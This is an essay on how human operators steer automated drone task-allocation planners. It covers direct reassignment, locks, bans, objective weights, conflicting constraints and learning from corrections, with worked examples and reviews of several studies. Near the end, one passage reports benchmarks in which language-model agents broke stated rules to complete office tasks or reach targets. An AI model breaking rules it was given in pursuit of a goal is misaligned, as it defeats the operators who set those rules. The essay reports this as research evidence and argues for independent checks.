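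People did worse by hand than with software in an office scheduling task. In *Argumentation for Explainable Workforce Optimisation*, Leigh, Letsios and colleagues (2025) asked 28 employees of Terranova, which makes software for utility companies, to repair work schedules that were inefficient or broke a rule. The employees answered half the questions by hand and half with a tool that checked schedules and suggested changes. They got 54% of answers right by hand and 74% with the tool, and their median time per question was 368 seconds by hand and 71 with the tool. One sample question had only two workers and four jobs.

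The contrast with the drone study is partly due to scoring. Leigh and colleagues counted a schedule as correct only if it passed the tool's checks for both efficiency and broken rules. A plan 2% worse than the best could therefore count as wrong in their study and as a good result in Klein Koerkamp's. Marking answers with the tool's own checks also favours the tool, whose suggestions were sometimes worse than solutions people found by hand. On one question its suggestions looped, and only 29% of respondents gave a correct schedule.

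More importantly, participants in both studies did the planner's job. They had no private knowledge, so we can learn about the drawbacks of editing by hand from the results, but little about its benefits.

Zajic and colleagues describe schedulers working on a real weekly schedule for 15 units who found a swap that would keep two units running together on a return trip and avoid an unnecessary exchange of locomotives. The simulation predicted three more minutes of delay across the group, but they accepted the swap because they thought the simpler operation was worth it. This is direct reassignment at its best, because the schedulers had a good reason that the delay score leaves out and could weigh it against a predicted delay. However, the schedulers were two experts who helped write the paper, and they were planning in advance with time to compare alternatives. They report significant time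 savings but give no measurements.

Patel and Pinciroli's experiment is closer to live control. Fourteen pairs of students used eight real robots to move two objects into place. In one condition, each student could drag an object's image to its destination and let the robots plan how to carry it, or move individual robots. In the second condition, one student could control only objects and their partner only robots. The median time was 7.93 minutes when both students could choose and 10.63 minutes when they couldn't, but the difference was not statistically significant. Of the 28 students, 25 preferred having the choice.

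When they could do both, the students tended to set a destination to move objects over longer distances, then control individual robots to place them precisely. Direct control seems to have been most useful for details that a general goal left unfinished. The students' preference for the unrestricted condition is harder to interpret, because the restricted condition also confined each student to one part of the field, and they may simply have disliked being unable to help each other.

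### Explaining an order afterwards

If something goes wrong at site Y, an operator who sent A there can say so and give the road as the reason. An operator who raised $w$ from 0.2 to 0.6 can also report that change, but the planner chose which drones moved as a result. This makes a direct order easier to review. The operator's account may still be incomplete, because they also sent B on a 12-minute trip and may have no reason for that except that they needed a drone at X.

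People can also give unreliable accounts of how they reached a decision. After each run, Klein Koerkamp asked participants whether they had looked for the best solution or just an acceptable one, and whether they had followed a plan or improvised. Some gave the answer opposite to what they had visibly done. Gupta noticed the same problem.

A record made at the time of a reassignment is more reliable than memory. Zajic and colleagues' system stores each swap in a history, labelled with the two units involved, and lets schedulers return to any earlier version. They can also save a version with a note explaining why it is worth keeping. During a mission, an operator may only have time to pick a reason, such as a hazard or a faulty sensor, from a short list. Even that would help reviewers distinguish orders based on new information from those based on habit.

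### Large groups and exceptions

The main objection to direct reassignment is that it takes more work as the number of vehicles grows, especially when each reassignment leaves another task to cover.

The Delft experiments give mixed evidence on this. Klein Koerkamp's participants clicked more in larger scenarios but did not report significantly more mental effort. Gupta's participants reported more effort when two drones were badly depleted than when one was, but the scenarios with two also had twice as many drones in total. In both experiments, participants repaired a plan that software had already made, which is much easier than allocating every task by hand.

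This suggests a reply to the objection, which is to let the planner make most assignments and keep direct orders for exceptions. In the earlier example of a hundred separate trios of drones, with $w$ at 0.4, if only one trio has a road problem, swapping A and B in that trio takes two commands. Raising $w$ to 0.6 would also take A off the road, but it would needlessly reassign 198 drones in the other trios.

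The number of exceptions will probably still grow with the group. If one trio in fifty has a problem that the planner's data doesn't show, a hundred trios need four commands and a thousand need forty. Forty commands are manageable compared with commanding 3,000 drones individually. Finding the twenty affected trios could be much harder, because the operator has to check individual routes to notice that one passes a road.

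The reply also assumes that people will intervene only in exceptional cases. The car-parts buyers didn't, and their useful decisions on new products did not make up for their losses on everything else. George Mason University suggests that buyers instead choose which products to stock and let the algorithm distribute them among stores. A drone operator could similarly settle the few assignments they know something about and leave the rest to the planner. Direct reassignment alone doesn't allow this, because the software does not recompute the other assignments after the operator's order.

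## The case for fixing some choices and recomputing the rest

An operator who only cares where drone A goes can fix that assignment with a constraint and let the planner search for good assignments for the other drones. The constraint adds a fact or judgement that the planner lacks.

Klau, Lesh and colleagues (2009) argue more generally for this division of work in *Human-guided search*, a survey of their own project on interactive optimisation. Like Thomer, they say that optimisation software usually solves only an approximation of its users' real problem. They also argue that people find it easier to trust, justify and modify a solution they helped to build.

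### Locks, bans, bounds and required orders

Besides locks and bounds, an operator can use bans and required orders. A ban forbids a pairing. In the notation of Choi and colleagues, banning A from X adds the condition $x_{AX} = 0$, while locking A to Y adds $x_{AY} = 1$. A required order makes one task wait for another. For example, in the helicopter missions that Strenzke and Schulte use in *The MMP* to test a planner for several aircraft, drones have to scout a landing site before the helicopter lands there.

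Lippi, Di Lillo and Marino (2022), in *A Task Allocation Framework for Human Multi-Robot Collaborative Settings*, put several of these conditions into one planner for mixed teams of people and robots. A worker can mark a task 1 for wanting it or 0 for not wanting it. The planner treats these preferences as absolute, so a 1 works as a lock and a 0 as a ban. If one task has to precede another, the later task can't start until the earlier one has finished. Each task must also reach a minimum quality, which is like a bound on a single task instead of a total. Among the plans that meet these conditions, the planner looks for the best combination of short duration, low workload and high quality. Only the people in the team can state preferences, and only about their own work, but an operator's lock on a drone would take the same mathematical form.

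### What a lock does to the three drones

With A locked to Y, the planner picks plan 4, the better of the two plans that send A there.

| Intervention | A | B | C | Total time | Total exposure | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (plan 1) | X | Y | Z | 13 | 19 | 16.8 |
| Swap A and B by hand (plan 3) | Y | X | Z | 23 | 17 | 26.4 |
| Lock A to Y (plan 4) | Y | Z | X | 21 | 5 | 22.0 |

The lock gives a better plan than the manual swap, with the last drone reaching its site after 9 minutes instead of 12. However, it changes all three drones' tasks when the operator asked to move only one. The lock also produces a plan that retuning cannot.

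Plan 4 scores 5.2 points worse than plan 1, so the operator has to decide whether keeping A off the road is worth the difference. If a planner always finds the best plan, adding a constraint can never improve the plan's score, because a constraint only removes possible plans.

The operator's reason for moving A was the road on its route to X, so a ban on that pairing would express the reason more directly. It leaves four plans, and the best is still plan 4. But plan 6, which sends A to Z, is only 0.2 points behind. The two tie when

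$$21 + 5w = 22 + w, \quad \text{so} \quad w = 0.25.$$

With a weight above 0.25, the planner would send A to Z under the ban but still to Y under the lock. If the planner finds the best plan, the ban can't give a worse score than the lock, because it allows every plan the lock allows and two more. An operator who wants A off the road should therefore probably use the ban, and keep the lock for cases where A itself has to be at Y.

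### How max-sum handles a lock

Ramchurn and colleagues built locks into max-sum, a decentralised algorithm that allocates tasks by passing numerical messages. The algorithm starts with a graph that links each drone to the tasks it could do. Each task's utility depends on the drones' travel times, the task's priority and how well the drones suit it.

The messages travel in both directions along the links. A message from a task to a drone gives a value for each of the drone's options, assuming that the other drones linked to the task choose whatever works best with it. A message from a drone to a task adds up the values that the drone has received from its other tasks. Once the messages have settled, drone $i$ takes the option with the highest total:

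$$x_i^* = \arg\max_{x_i \in D_i} \sum_j r_{j \to i}(x_i)$$

Here $D_i$ is the drone's set of options and $r_{j \to i}$ is the message from task $j$. In practice, a base station computes the tasks' messages, which take more processing than small drones can easily provide.

When the operator locks drone $i$ to a task, the software deletes the drone's links to every other task, leaving only one task in $D_i$. The other drones keep all their options, but the messages they receive now reflect where the locked drone is going. If the operator locks A to Y and each site needs one drone, B and C gain nothing by going to Y, so they divide X and Z between them. If a task needs two drones and the operator has locked one to it, the algorithm chooses the second.

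The same mechanism handles the loss of a drone. The software removes the drone from the graph, and the remaining drones and tasks exchange messages until they reach a new plan. Designers have to decide separately whether the operator's earlier locks should still apply.

### An experiment with drone losses

Ramchurn and colleagues tested this planner with 40 participants, 26 of them computer science undergraduates, who worked in pairs. One created tasks and allocated six simulated drones to them, while the other watched the drones' camera feeds and labelled targets. Each run lasted up to ten minutes and had 20 hidden targets, with hints about where to look.

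All 20 pairs completed four runs. In two, the operator allocated every drone by hand. In the other two, max-sum proposed an allocation, and the operator could lock a drone to a task by clicking both, after which the algorithm reallocated the rest. With each method, the pairs did one run without losses and then one in which three drones dropped out at unpredictable times. Half the pairs started with manual allocation and half with max-sum.

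| Condition | Manual allocations per run | Self-rated workload |
|---|---|---|
| By hand, no losses | 27.4 | 28.9 |
| Planner with locks, no losses | 5.7 | 35.2 |
| By hand, three losses | 24.5 | 31.0 |
| Planner with locks, three losses | 4.9 | 29.9 |

The planner saved operators effort. They made about five manual allocations per run with it, compared with about 25 without it. They also clicked significantly less, whether or not they lost drones, and saved an average of 32 clicks in the runs with losses.

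This didn't help the pairs find more targets. After losses, they completed an average of 5.9 tasks with the planner and 2.6 by hand, but the difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.052). It was significant for tasks in which a drone went to a single point (p = 0.041), but not for searches of a whole region (p = 0.163). The standard deviation with the planner was 8.1, larger than the average, so a few pairs probably completed far more tasks than most.

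Operators rated their workload 6.3 points higher with the planner when no drones dropped out, and 1.1 points lower when three did. This interaction was significant (p = 0.024). Because the second difference is so small, the result is better evidence that the planner's extra workload disappears when drones drop out than that the planner makes losses easier to handle.

Operators may have found the planner demanding because they felt they had to check it. One said, "I would watch the next allocation from the corner of my eye." Some replaced one drone with another, disagreed with how max-sum rearranged the rest, and then changed those assignments by hand too. For these operators, the planner's repair created more work, which is a serious problem for a method meant to spare them from dealing with the rest of the plan. Ramchurn and colleagues don't report how often this happened, but with about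 five manual allocations per run, it can't have happened constantly.

Participants also wanted to give instructions that a lock can't express, such as what the other drones should do if a particular one dropped out. Some worked around this by sending two drones to an important area in case they lost one. Ramchurn and colleagues concluded that operators should have more control over the kinds of plans a planner suggests, instead of being given a plan to correct. This conclusion resembles the case for changing the objective, even though their own planner used locks.

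The main limitation is that the manual condition had no planner. Operators made every allocation themselves, whereas direct reassignment normally means changing a few assignments in a plan that software has already made. The experiment therefore shows that a planner with locks takes less effort than no planner, but not that locking A to Y works better than sending A there by hand and leaving the rest of the plan alone.

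The effect of losses is also hard to separate from tiredness, because the pairs' performance fell over the session and they did the run with losses second for each method.

### Human guidance of a search

Comparing a planner that people can constrain with the same planner working alone would at least show what the human adds. Klau and colleagues made this comparison for several optimisation problems, including delivery routes. Their system gives each element of a solution, such as a customer on a route, one of three levels of mobility. The software can move high-mobility elements freely, but it can shift medium-mobility elements only as a result of moving a high-mobility one. Low-mobility elements are in effect locked, because the software can't change them at all.

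These settings can shrink a problem dramatically. Suppose seven items are in numerical order and the software can only swap neighbours. There are 5,040 possible orderings. If the user gives item 3 low mobility and items 5 and 6 medium mobility, items 1 and 2 can still swap, and items 4 to 7 can take any order that keeps 5 before 6. That leaves 2 × 12 = 24 orderings. (Klau and colleagues give 12 for their version of this example, which seems to leave out the swap of the first two items.)

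In one experiment, four trained students guided a search algorithm for ten minutes at a time. Without guidance, the same algorithm needed an average of 61 minutes to match their results on a delivery problem and 79 minutes on a graph-drawing problem. On the delivery problem, guided search beat ten minutes of unguided search in 16 of 20 trials, but it beat two and a half hours of unguided search in only four.

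Results on a standard set of vehicle routing problems were similar. After 90 minutes of preparatory computing and 90 minutes of human guidance, the solutions used an average of 11.88 vehicles, compared with 12.06 when the same software ran alone for 20 hours and 11.5 in the best known solutions.

People seem to help most when they can see which part of a solution is already good. When packing rectangles into a small space, users froze the well-packed areas and had the software work on the rest. In about 15 minutes, they found packings closer to optimal than those the software had found alone in two hours. But users struggled to guide a protein-folding search, perhaps because its geometry is unintuitive.

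Locks account for only part of these gains, because users could also edit solutions by hand and return to earlier ones. The experiments are also old, and much faster computers and better algorithms have probably reduced the advantage of a person who could once save an hour of computing.

The users in these experiments had no private information, and Klau and colleagues judged their solutions by the software's own objective. These users set constraints to direct the computation, whereas the drone operator sets one to add a fact about a road. The two uses can overlap, as they do in Strenzke and Schulte's planner. The operator gives tasks to three drones, and one copy of the planner treats those tasks as fixed and completes the plan. A second copy plans without them, so that an assistant program can compare the two plans' costs and check whether the operator's choices look poor.

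Constraints can't improve the best possible plan, but they can help a planner find a good one when time is short. Strenzke and Schulte give a single example, in which the copy of the planner constrained by the operator's tasks had found the better plan after 16 seconds. Their trial with four German Army helicopter pilots did not test whether constraints improved the plans, though the pilots rated the assistant's proposals as rather useful.

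### MAPGEN and the Mars rovers

NASA used constraints of this kind to plan the daily activities of Spirit and Opportunity, the two rovers that landed on Mars in January 2004. *Mixed-Initiative Planning in MAPGEN*, by Bresina, Jónsson and colleagues, describes the software, which scheduled each rover's activities for the following day but did not divide tasks between the rovers. Scientists deliberately requested more observations than a rover had the resources to make, and an operator used MAPGEN to turn the requests into a plan that followed the safety rules.

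MAPGEN enforced its constraints continuously. If the operator dragged an activity to a new time, the software kept it within the permitted range and shifted other activities as needed. Some constraints came from the scientists, who might ask for at least 30 minutes between atmospheric measurements. The software added others to set the order of activities that couldn't overlap. An ordinary move kept that order and pushed the neighbouring activity along. To reverse the order, operators could use a "super-move", which temporarily relaxed the constraints the software had added.

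Operators could also choose how much of the planning to automate. One command planned everything, another inserted selected observations into the existing plan, and a third placed a single activity as close as possible to a time the operator chose. The first command fitted in nearly as many observations as possible, but operators rarely used it because they had to defend each plan at an approval meeting and its plans were hard to explain. Those plans also often failed to meet preferences that nobody had encoded. Operators more often added a few observations at a time, which gave similar results and let them understand and adjust the plan as it grew.

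This is good evidence that operators value being able to settle a plan piece by piece, even when the software can produce a complete one. But the conditions favoured working this way, because operators had hours to plan and had to explain their plans to colleagues. Someone supervising drones in flight may have only seconds.

MAPGEN's constraints also couldn't express preferences directly. A scientist could require a spectrometer reading between 10:00 and 15:00 but couldn't ask for it to be as close to noon as possible. Operators could approximate such a preference by repeatedly tightening and loosening constraints, but Bresina and colleagues considered this too slow. Some operators also wanted to tell the software to leave part of the plan unchanged, but it didn't have that option. Later planners have added controls of this kind. *From Perception to Symbolic Task Planning* (2026), for example,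 describes a planner for human-robot assembly that preserves unchanged assignments after a person intervenes.

Despite these problems, staff were still using MAPGEN for both rovers after more than two years of operations, according to *Mixed-Initiative Planning in Space Mission Operations*.

### Constraints that cannot all hold

Operators who add constraints one at a time can end up with a set that no plan satisfies. Suppose the operator has locked A to Y and then learns that B and C would also pass the road on their way to X. If the operator bans both from X, no drone can go there. The planner can then cover all three sites only if the operator drops one of the three constraints.

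| Constraint the operator drops | Best plan left | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A locked to Y | 1 | 16.8 |
| C banned from X | 4 | 22.0 |
| B banned from X | 3 | 26.4 |

Dropping the lock on A gives the best score, but it would send A back past the road. The planner shouldn't make this choice by score alone, because the score doesn't account for the reason behind all three constraints. The operator might know that C is the hardest drone to spot, or might prefer to leave X unvisited.

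Software can help by showing which constraints conflict. A minimal conflicting set is a group of constraints that can't all hold, but dropping any one of them would resolve that conflict. One way to find such a set is to remove constraints one at a time, putting each back only if the remaining ones no longer conflict.

A minimal correction set is a group of constraints whose removal makes a plan possible, with none removed unnecessarily. In the example, all three constraints form one conflicting set, and each alone is a correction set. With several conflicts, a correction set must include at least one constraint from each.

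Strahl, Hall and colleagues (2024), from Airbus and KU Leuven, built both ideas into a prototype that assigns about 20 teams of workers to industrial tasks. Users can work through the conflicts and choose a constraint to relax in each one. They can also ask for a correction set, accept only some of its suggestions and have the software compute another. A third option makes the tasks optional and gives each one a weight, so that the planner drops the least important, but this brings back the problem of choosing good weights.

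On generated test problems, the prototype found a conflict in an average of 0.6 seconds for a six-hour schedule and 1.1 seconds for a full day. That speed is enough for many missions, but the average conflict involved ten constraints, which is a lot to read with drones in the air. Strahl and colleagues had planned user studies but not yet run them.

Conflicts in MAPGEN could be much larger, involving hundreds of constraints, many of them ordering decisions that the software had made itself. Operators found the explanations of these conflicts useful when they edited constraints, but only the developers used them when building plans. Bresina and colleagues found that grouping related constraints typically made an explanation about ten times shorter, but it could still contain dozens of items.

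Some planners can't establish that a conflict exists. When timing constraints ruled out every plan, Strenzke and Schulte's planner kept searching, so they had to set a time limit. If a planner runs out of time, the operator doesn't know whether the problem is impossible or just difficult.

More recently, researchers have tried to make conflicts easier to discuss. Senthooran, Klapperstueck and colleagues (2021), in *Human-Centred Feasibility Restoration*, combined existing techniques into a general method for showing users how to make a problem solvable again, and evaluated it on two real applications. Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation*, use language models to translate between users and a planner. In their example, a parent wants to go shopping, cook dinner and take the children to a match, but cooking clashes with the match. If the parent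 asks how to find time to cook, the planner computes which activity would have to be dropped, and a language model explains that the parent would need to cancel the match. In a pilot study, people often struggled to think of questions, so the system also suggests some.

The right constraint to relax can depend on the mission's purpose. Delft participants, for example, sacrificed drones to deliver medicine but not to deliver coffee. Gupta recommends testing a system in which operators adjust the objective and constraints of an impossible problem, and an algorithm then optimises the plan.

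## Whether the operator's intention survives the next replan

An operator who sends drone A to site Y may want that specific pairing, perhaps because A carries the only camera that suits Y. Or the pairing may only serve another purpose, such as keeping drones off the road on A's route to X. The same plan satisfies both aims at first, but a later replan can keep A at Y after that purpose no longer applies, or send another drone to Y in a way that defeats it.

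Armies face the same problem when they give orders to people. The U.S. Army's *Mission Command* (2019), as quoted in From the Green Notebook's *The Science and Art of Command* (2022), defines a commander's intent as a short statement of an operation's purpose and the result the commander wants. It should let subordinates act without further orders "even when the operation does not unfold as planned". The U.S. Army's older manual *ADRP 6-0* (2012) traces this style of command to a German tradition that obliged officers to understand a task's broader purpose and do whatever the situation required. A planner can do something similar only if someone has put the purpose into its objective, constraints or task list.

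### Three replans

The table shows what the planner does after each kind of intervention, assuming that it finds the best plan and that each remaining drone serves one site. The weight $w$ is 0.2 except in the last column.

| Reason for the replan | Order by hand, no record | A locked to Y | A banned from X | w raised to 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timer | A–X, B–Y, C–Z | A–Y, B–Z, C–X | A–Y, B–Z, C–X | A–Z, B–Y, C–X |
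| C drops out | A–X, B–Y | A–Y, B–Z | A–Y, B–Z | A–X, B–Y |
| A drops out | B–Y, C–Z | B–Y, C–Z | B–Y, C–Z | B–Y, C–X |

If the planner has no record of a direct order, a replan triggered by a timer will undo it, even if nothing has happened in the mission. The planner's inputs are the same as before, so it returns to plan 1 and sends A back to X. Software that proposed any plan at least 5% better than the current one, as OPS-USERS does, would propose plan 1 almost immediately, because it scores 36% better than plan 3, the swap the operator made by hand.

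Some planners would leave A at Y for a while anyway. *Integrating LLMs and Digital Twins for Adaptive Multi-Robot Task Allocation in Construction* (2025) describes a planner that keeps ongoing and completed tasks fixed when it replans, and penalises changes to other assignments. The order would survive if A had already started its task, and would otherwise depend on the size of the penalty. Going back from plan 3 to plan 1 changes two drones' tasks and saves 9.6 points, so the penalty would have to exceed 4.8 points per drone to prevent this. The penalty also protects the planner's own earlier choices as strongly as the operator's.

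The lock works as intended when C drops out. The planner keeps A at Y and sends B to Z, for a score of 13.0, whereas without the lock it would send A to X and B to Y, for a score of 9.8.

The higher weight is less reliable after a replan. With all three drones, raising $w$ to 0.6 takes A off the road, because plan 6 sends it to Z. With only A and B left, the planner chooses to send A to X and B to Y, which scores 13.4, over sending A to Z and B to Y, which scores 13.6. A therefore goes back past the road, although the operator hasn't changed the setting. The weight sets how much exposure counts in general, so it kept A off the road only as a by-product.

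When A drops out, the lock lapses. This is harmless if the operator only wanted to protect A. But suppose the operator chose A for Y because A's route crosses a bridge that someone needs to see. The planner now sends B to Y by a different route. The display shows a drone covering Y, so the operator may not notice that nobody will see the bridge.

The road can cause a similar problem. If a replacement drone, D, launches from A's old position with the same travel times and exposure scores, the planner returns to plan 1 with D in A's place. D then flies past the road, because the lock applied only to A. A ban on A would fail for the same reason.

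Operators can avoid some of these failures by giving the planner their purpose. They could forbid every drone from using the route past the road, or add the bridge as a task. The bridge would stay on the task list even if the vehicles swapped it, but it would be a fourth job for three drones unless the planner could combine it with the visit to Y. The planner might also drop it for other work, as sometimes happened to operators' search tasks in Clare and colleagues' experiment.

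### Locks that outlast their reasons

If the hostile observers leave the road, the lock still forces the planner to use plan 4 instead of plan 1, which loses 5.2 points. If C then drops out, the loss falls to 3.2 points, but the lock also causes site X to go unvisited instead of site Z. The planner can't detect that the lock is out of date, because the road was never in its data.

Software could at least plan once with each lock and once without it to show how many points the lock loses, much as Strenzke and Schulte's assistant does for tasks an operator has assigned. This would help operators decide which locks to review, but they couldn't tell from it which reasons for locks no longer apply, since the lock on A already lost 5.2 points when the operator had a good reason for it.

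An expiry time removes the need to remember old locks, but the operator has to guess how long the reason for the lock will last. If the lock on A expires too late, the plan is 5.2 points worse than necessary, but if it expires too early, A flies past the observers. For hazards, it is probably better for the software to ask the operator when the time is up and keep the lock until the operator answers. For a lock that only concerns the pairing, A's arrival at Y may be a better end point than any fixed time.

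Recording the reason for each lock would help too. If several locks share the reason "observers on the road", the operator can find and remove them together when the observers leave. But a written note doesn't affect the planner and takes time to write. From the Green Notebook says a commander's intent should fit on five or six lines, but that officers are unlikely to have time to write one for every task. Choosing "hazard" from a list is faster, though it doesn't identify the hazard or the other drones that should avoid it.

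Operators could also prepare conditional orders, which some of Ramchurn and colleagues' participants wanted, but these can easily repeat the original problem. With "If A drops out, send B to Y", the planner does what it would have done anyway, and nobody sees the bridge. "If A drops out, send another drone over the bridge" would work only if the planner has the bridge in its data, and in that case a task would achieve the same result without a condition.

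Conditional orders seem more useful when the operator's priorities depend on what happens, for example "if we lose a drone, leave Z unvisited". Even then, operators can prepare for only a few cases, since a group of ten drones can lose one drone in 10 ways and two drones in 45 ways.

### Learning weights from the operator's corrections

Software could instead try to infer the operator's reasons from the corrections they make. Most research on this involves robot arms. Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, point out that a conventional arm gives way when someone pushes it but returns to its original path when they let go. This is much like a planner that undoes an unrecorded order. Their arm instead treats a push as evidence that its objective is wrong, and updates the weights by

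$$\hat\theta^{t+1} = \hat\theta^t + \alpha\left(\Phi(\xi_h^t) - \Phi(\xi_r^t)\right)$$

Here $\hat\theta^t$ is the current estimate of the weights, $\xi_r^t$ is the path the robot planned, and $\xi_h^t$ is the path the person seems to want. $\Phi$ adds up each feature along a path, such as height above the table, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the update. If the corrected path has more of a feature than the planned one, the weight on that feature rises.

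In a study, ten participants spent less time and used less force correcting the learning arm than a conventional one. They rated the learning arm 5.1 out of 7 for understanding what they wanted, compared with 1.7 for the conventional arm, but did not find it more predictable.

For the drones, the signs reverse because the planner minimises its score. Swapping A and B by hand adds 10 minutes to the total time and removes 2 points of exposure. With $\alpha$ at 0.01, the weight on time falls from 1 to 0.9 and the weight on exposure rises from 0.20 to 0.22. Plan 1 still has the best score, so the next replan sends A back to X.

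If the operator makes the same swap five times, the weights reach 0.5 and 0.3, and the planner switches to plan 6, which takes A off the road but sends it to Z. The software has inferred that the operator cares less about time and more about exposure. Neither is true, and the new weights now affect every drone. More corrections wouldn't help, because sending A to Y isn't the best choice under any positive weights on time and exposure.

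Losey and colleagues found that people trying to correct one feature often changed another by accident, so they tested a version that updates only the feature that changed most. In a study with 12 people, this version made fewer updates in the wrong direction. It also learned better weights when two features needed correcting, but the results were mixed when only one did. In the drone example, it would update time, which has nothing to do with the road.

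A more cautious approach is to check how well the known features explain a correction before learning from it. In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) update the objective less when the features explain the correction poorly, and not at all when it is certain that they don't explain it. This would keep the swap from distorting the objective, but it wouldn't keep A at Y, so the software would still need to store a lock or ask the operator for a reason.

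Recent systems collect more information than the correction itself. Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026), in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, simulated a robot arm that should avoid a laptop with a cup beside it. None of their models could learn that only the laptop mattered when the corrections changed the arm's motion. When the laptop moved and the arm's motion stayed the same, one model learned a preference close to the right one. The researchers generated the corrections, so we don't know how well ordinary users would do this. A drone system might similarly let operators add the road to the map or move it, and then say whether plan 1 is acceptable.

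People can also say why they are making a correction. *QuickLAP* (Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues, 2025) combines a physical correction with a spoken comment, which a language model interprets. In a driving simulation with a traffic cone and a puddle, the error in the learned weights was 0.08, compared with 0.59 for corrections alone. Weights were also more accurate in a study with 15 non-experts, although participants did not find the system significantly easier to use. Some of them said things like "move to the right lane", which describes an action but not the reason for it, and an operator who said "Send A to Y" would also leave out the reason.

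QuickLAP adjusts weights on features it already has, so it couldn't learn about the road. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) describes FLEX, a system that can add new features. If someone says "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", FLEX can add the laptop as something to avoid, extend this to other electronics and drop an irrelevant feature. In simulations with five corrections in a row, it kept performing well while rival methods got worse. Twelve participants rated it better than both rivals at understanding their intent.

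Of these approaches, FLEX comes closest to recording an operator's purpose. A comment about the road could become a rule for every drone, including replacements, but the software might wrongly apply that rule to all roads. FLEX relies on a language model's common sense, which its developers say fails for personal or counterintuitive preferences. It also does not use comments on how much a feature matters.

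Scheduling research is closer to task allocation. *Learn-n-Route* (Canoy, Bucarey and colleagues, 2021) learns the unstated preferences of people who plan vehicle routes from their past plans, and combines them with distance. The method needs past plans for similar sets of customers, which a drone operator in a new area won't have.

For *Learning Implicit Feasibility Constraints for Real-World Routing and Scheduling*, Abdellaoui, Boufous and colleagues (2026) had four years of data from a Canadian forestry company with about 110 trucks. They couldn't learn directly from the company's plans because staff often changed what the software produced, and didn't always log their changes or separate standing rules from reactions to road closures and breakdowns. The researchers instead generated cleaner examples using five rules the staff had described, such as a ban on certain trucks visiting a certain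 part of the forest.

Their software learned these rules well. With all five in force, their main method produced plans that cost an average of 1.64% more than plans from software that had the rules from the start. But the experiment leaves out the hardest part for the drone operator, telling a lasting preference from a response to one event. If the software learns from a single swap, it may turn a temporary hazard into a permanent change in the objective. It should probably treat a correction as a temporary lock until the operator repeats it in different situations or confirms it as a general rule.

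### Weights and constraints for prohibitions

The choice between weights and constraints matters most when the operator wants to rule something out. Suppose the planner adds a penalty of 6 points whenever A goes to X. At $w = 0.2$, plan 1 scores 22.8 and plan 4 scores 22.0, so A stays off the road. Then a headwind adds two minutes to C's trip to X. This raises plan 4's score to 24.0, so plan 1 becomes the best again and A flies past the road, even though nothing about A or the road has changed. If the operator had instead banned A from going to X, the planner would have kept plan 4.

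A much larger penalty would prevent this. In Abdellaoui and colleagues' tests, every method followed every rule once the penalty was large enough. They attribute this to the size of the penalty and note that it doesn't show the methods learned well. A penalty of 1,000 points would work as a ban for the three drones, but it could fail in a larger group if the total benefit of breaking the rule exceeded 1,000 points. Forbidding the trade is clearer if the operator never wants the planner to make it.

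Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, make a similar argument about training deep learning models. They say a fixed penalty sets a trade-off without specifying an acceptable level, so finding a suitable one often takes trial and error. Someone can also relax a requirement by lowering the penalty, which looks like routine tuning. A constraint sets a level that others can check, and it can produce solutions that no fixed penalty can. For the drones, capping the group's exposure at 10 with $w$ at 0.2 gives plan 4, which no value of $w$ produces without the cap.

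Ramirez and colleagues accept that penalties suit softer preferences and that constrained problems can be hard to solve. They also warn that a model can meet a constraint on its training data and break it on new data. Drones have a similar weakness, because wind could push A over the road even if the plan avoids it.

A constraint also depends on someone setting it correctly and changing it when the orders change. A ban on attacks would have prevented the rule violations in Clare and colleagues' experiment, but an operator who forgot to lift it would have failed to carry out the later orders to attack.

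Recording a prohibition also doesn't ensure compliance, especially if a language model reads the record. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Unfinished-Bench*, gave 12 language models office tasks that they could finish only by breaking a rule. When the software pushed the models to keep working until they finished, they broke the rule in 43.6% of runs if it was in an internal document and 8.5% if the user had stated it. In 98.3% of the violations of document rules, the model had received the text of the rule before it first used a work tool.

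The models ranged from 1.0% to 89.7% for rules in documents. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, 2025) also found a wide range, with violation rates from 0.0% to 62.8% among 12 models working towards performance targets. None of these models was allocating vehicles, so the rates don't carry over to drones. But they do suggest that if a language model translates an operator's order, separate software should reject any assignment that breaks a ban. That check wouldn't help if the model had translated the order into the wrong ban.

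### How to measure whether intentions survive

Researchers could test this by giving operators the same intention and varying only how they enter it. Lee and colleagues use a similar design when they move a rule from a document to the user's instructions and leave the rest of the task unchanged. In a drone experiment, operators would be given a purpose, such as getting a drone to look at the bridge, and would act on it with a direct order, a lock or a change to one of the planner's weights. The simulator would trigger the same replans in each condition, including one when the chosen drone is lost and one when the original reason for intervening no longer applies.

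The main measure should be how often the operator's purpose is still served after a replan. Counting only whether A is still at Y would favour locks, because a lock keeps A there by design for as long as A is flying. Researchers should also record how long operators take to notice a failure, and how long they leave outdated locks in place. Ramchurn and colleagues' experiment already included unpredictable drone losses, so a good first step would be to give its operators a purpose for each lock.

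## What else changes in the plan after an intervention

An operator can get drone A to site Y and still dislike how the new plan uses drones B and C. A side effect is a change in the plan that the operator neither asked for nor expected. Direct reassignment, locks and retuning can all cause side effects, but which looks worst depends on what we measure.

### Measures of side effects

The simplest measure is the share of assignments the operator left alone that changed anyway. Planning researchers have a similar concept called plan stability. *The Metrics Matter! On the Incompatibility of Different Flavors of Replanning* (2014) uses Fox and colleagues' 2006 definition of plan stability as the difference between an original plan and a new one.

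Counting changes gives them all equal weight, so it helps to measure how much worse the score gets as well. Researchers can also ask operators to predict the new plan before they see it, which shows whether they foresaw the changes.

None of these measures is enough on its own. If the operator sends A to Y by hand and does nothing else, no other assignment changes, but no drone goes to X and the score still leaves out the road. An unforeseen change can also be welcome. If new orders reverse a mission's priorities, an operator who retunes the planner presumably wants much of the plan to change.

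### Side effects among the three drones

The table compares the interventions, starting from plan 1 with $w$ at 0.2. Lower scores are better.

| Intervention | New plan | Drones that change site | Rise in score at w = 0.2 | A at Y? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap A and B by hand | A–Y, B–X, C–Z | 2 | 9.6 | Yes |
| Lock A to Y | A–Y, B–Z, C–X | 3 | 5.2 | Yes |
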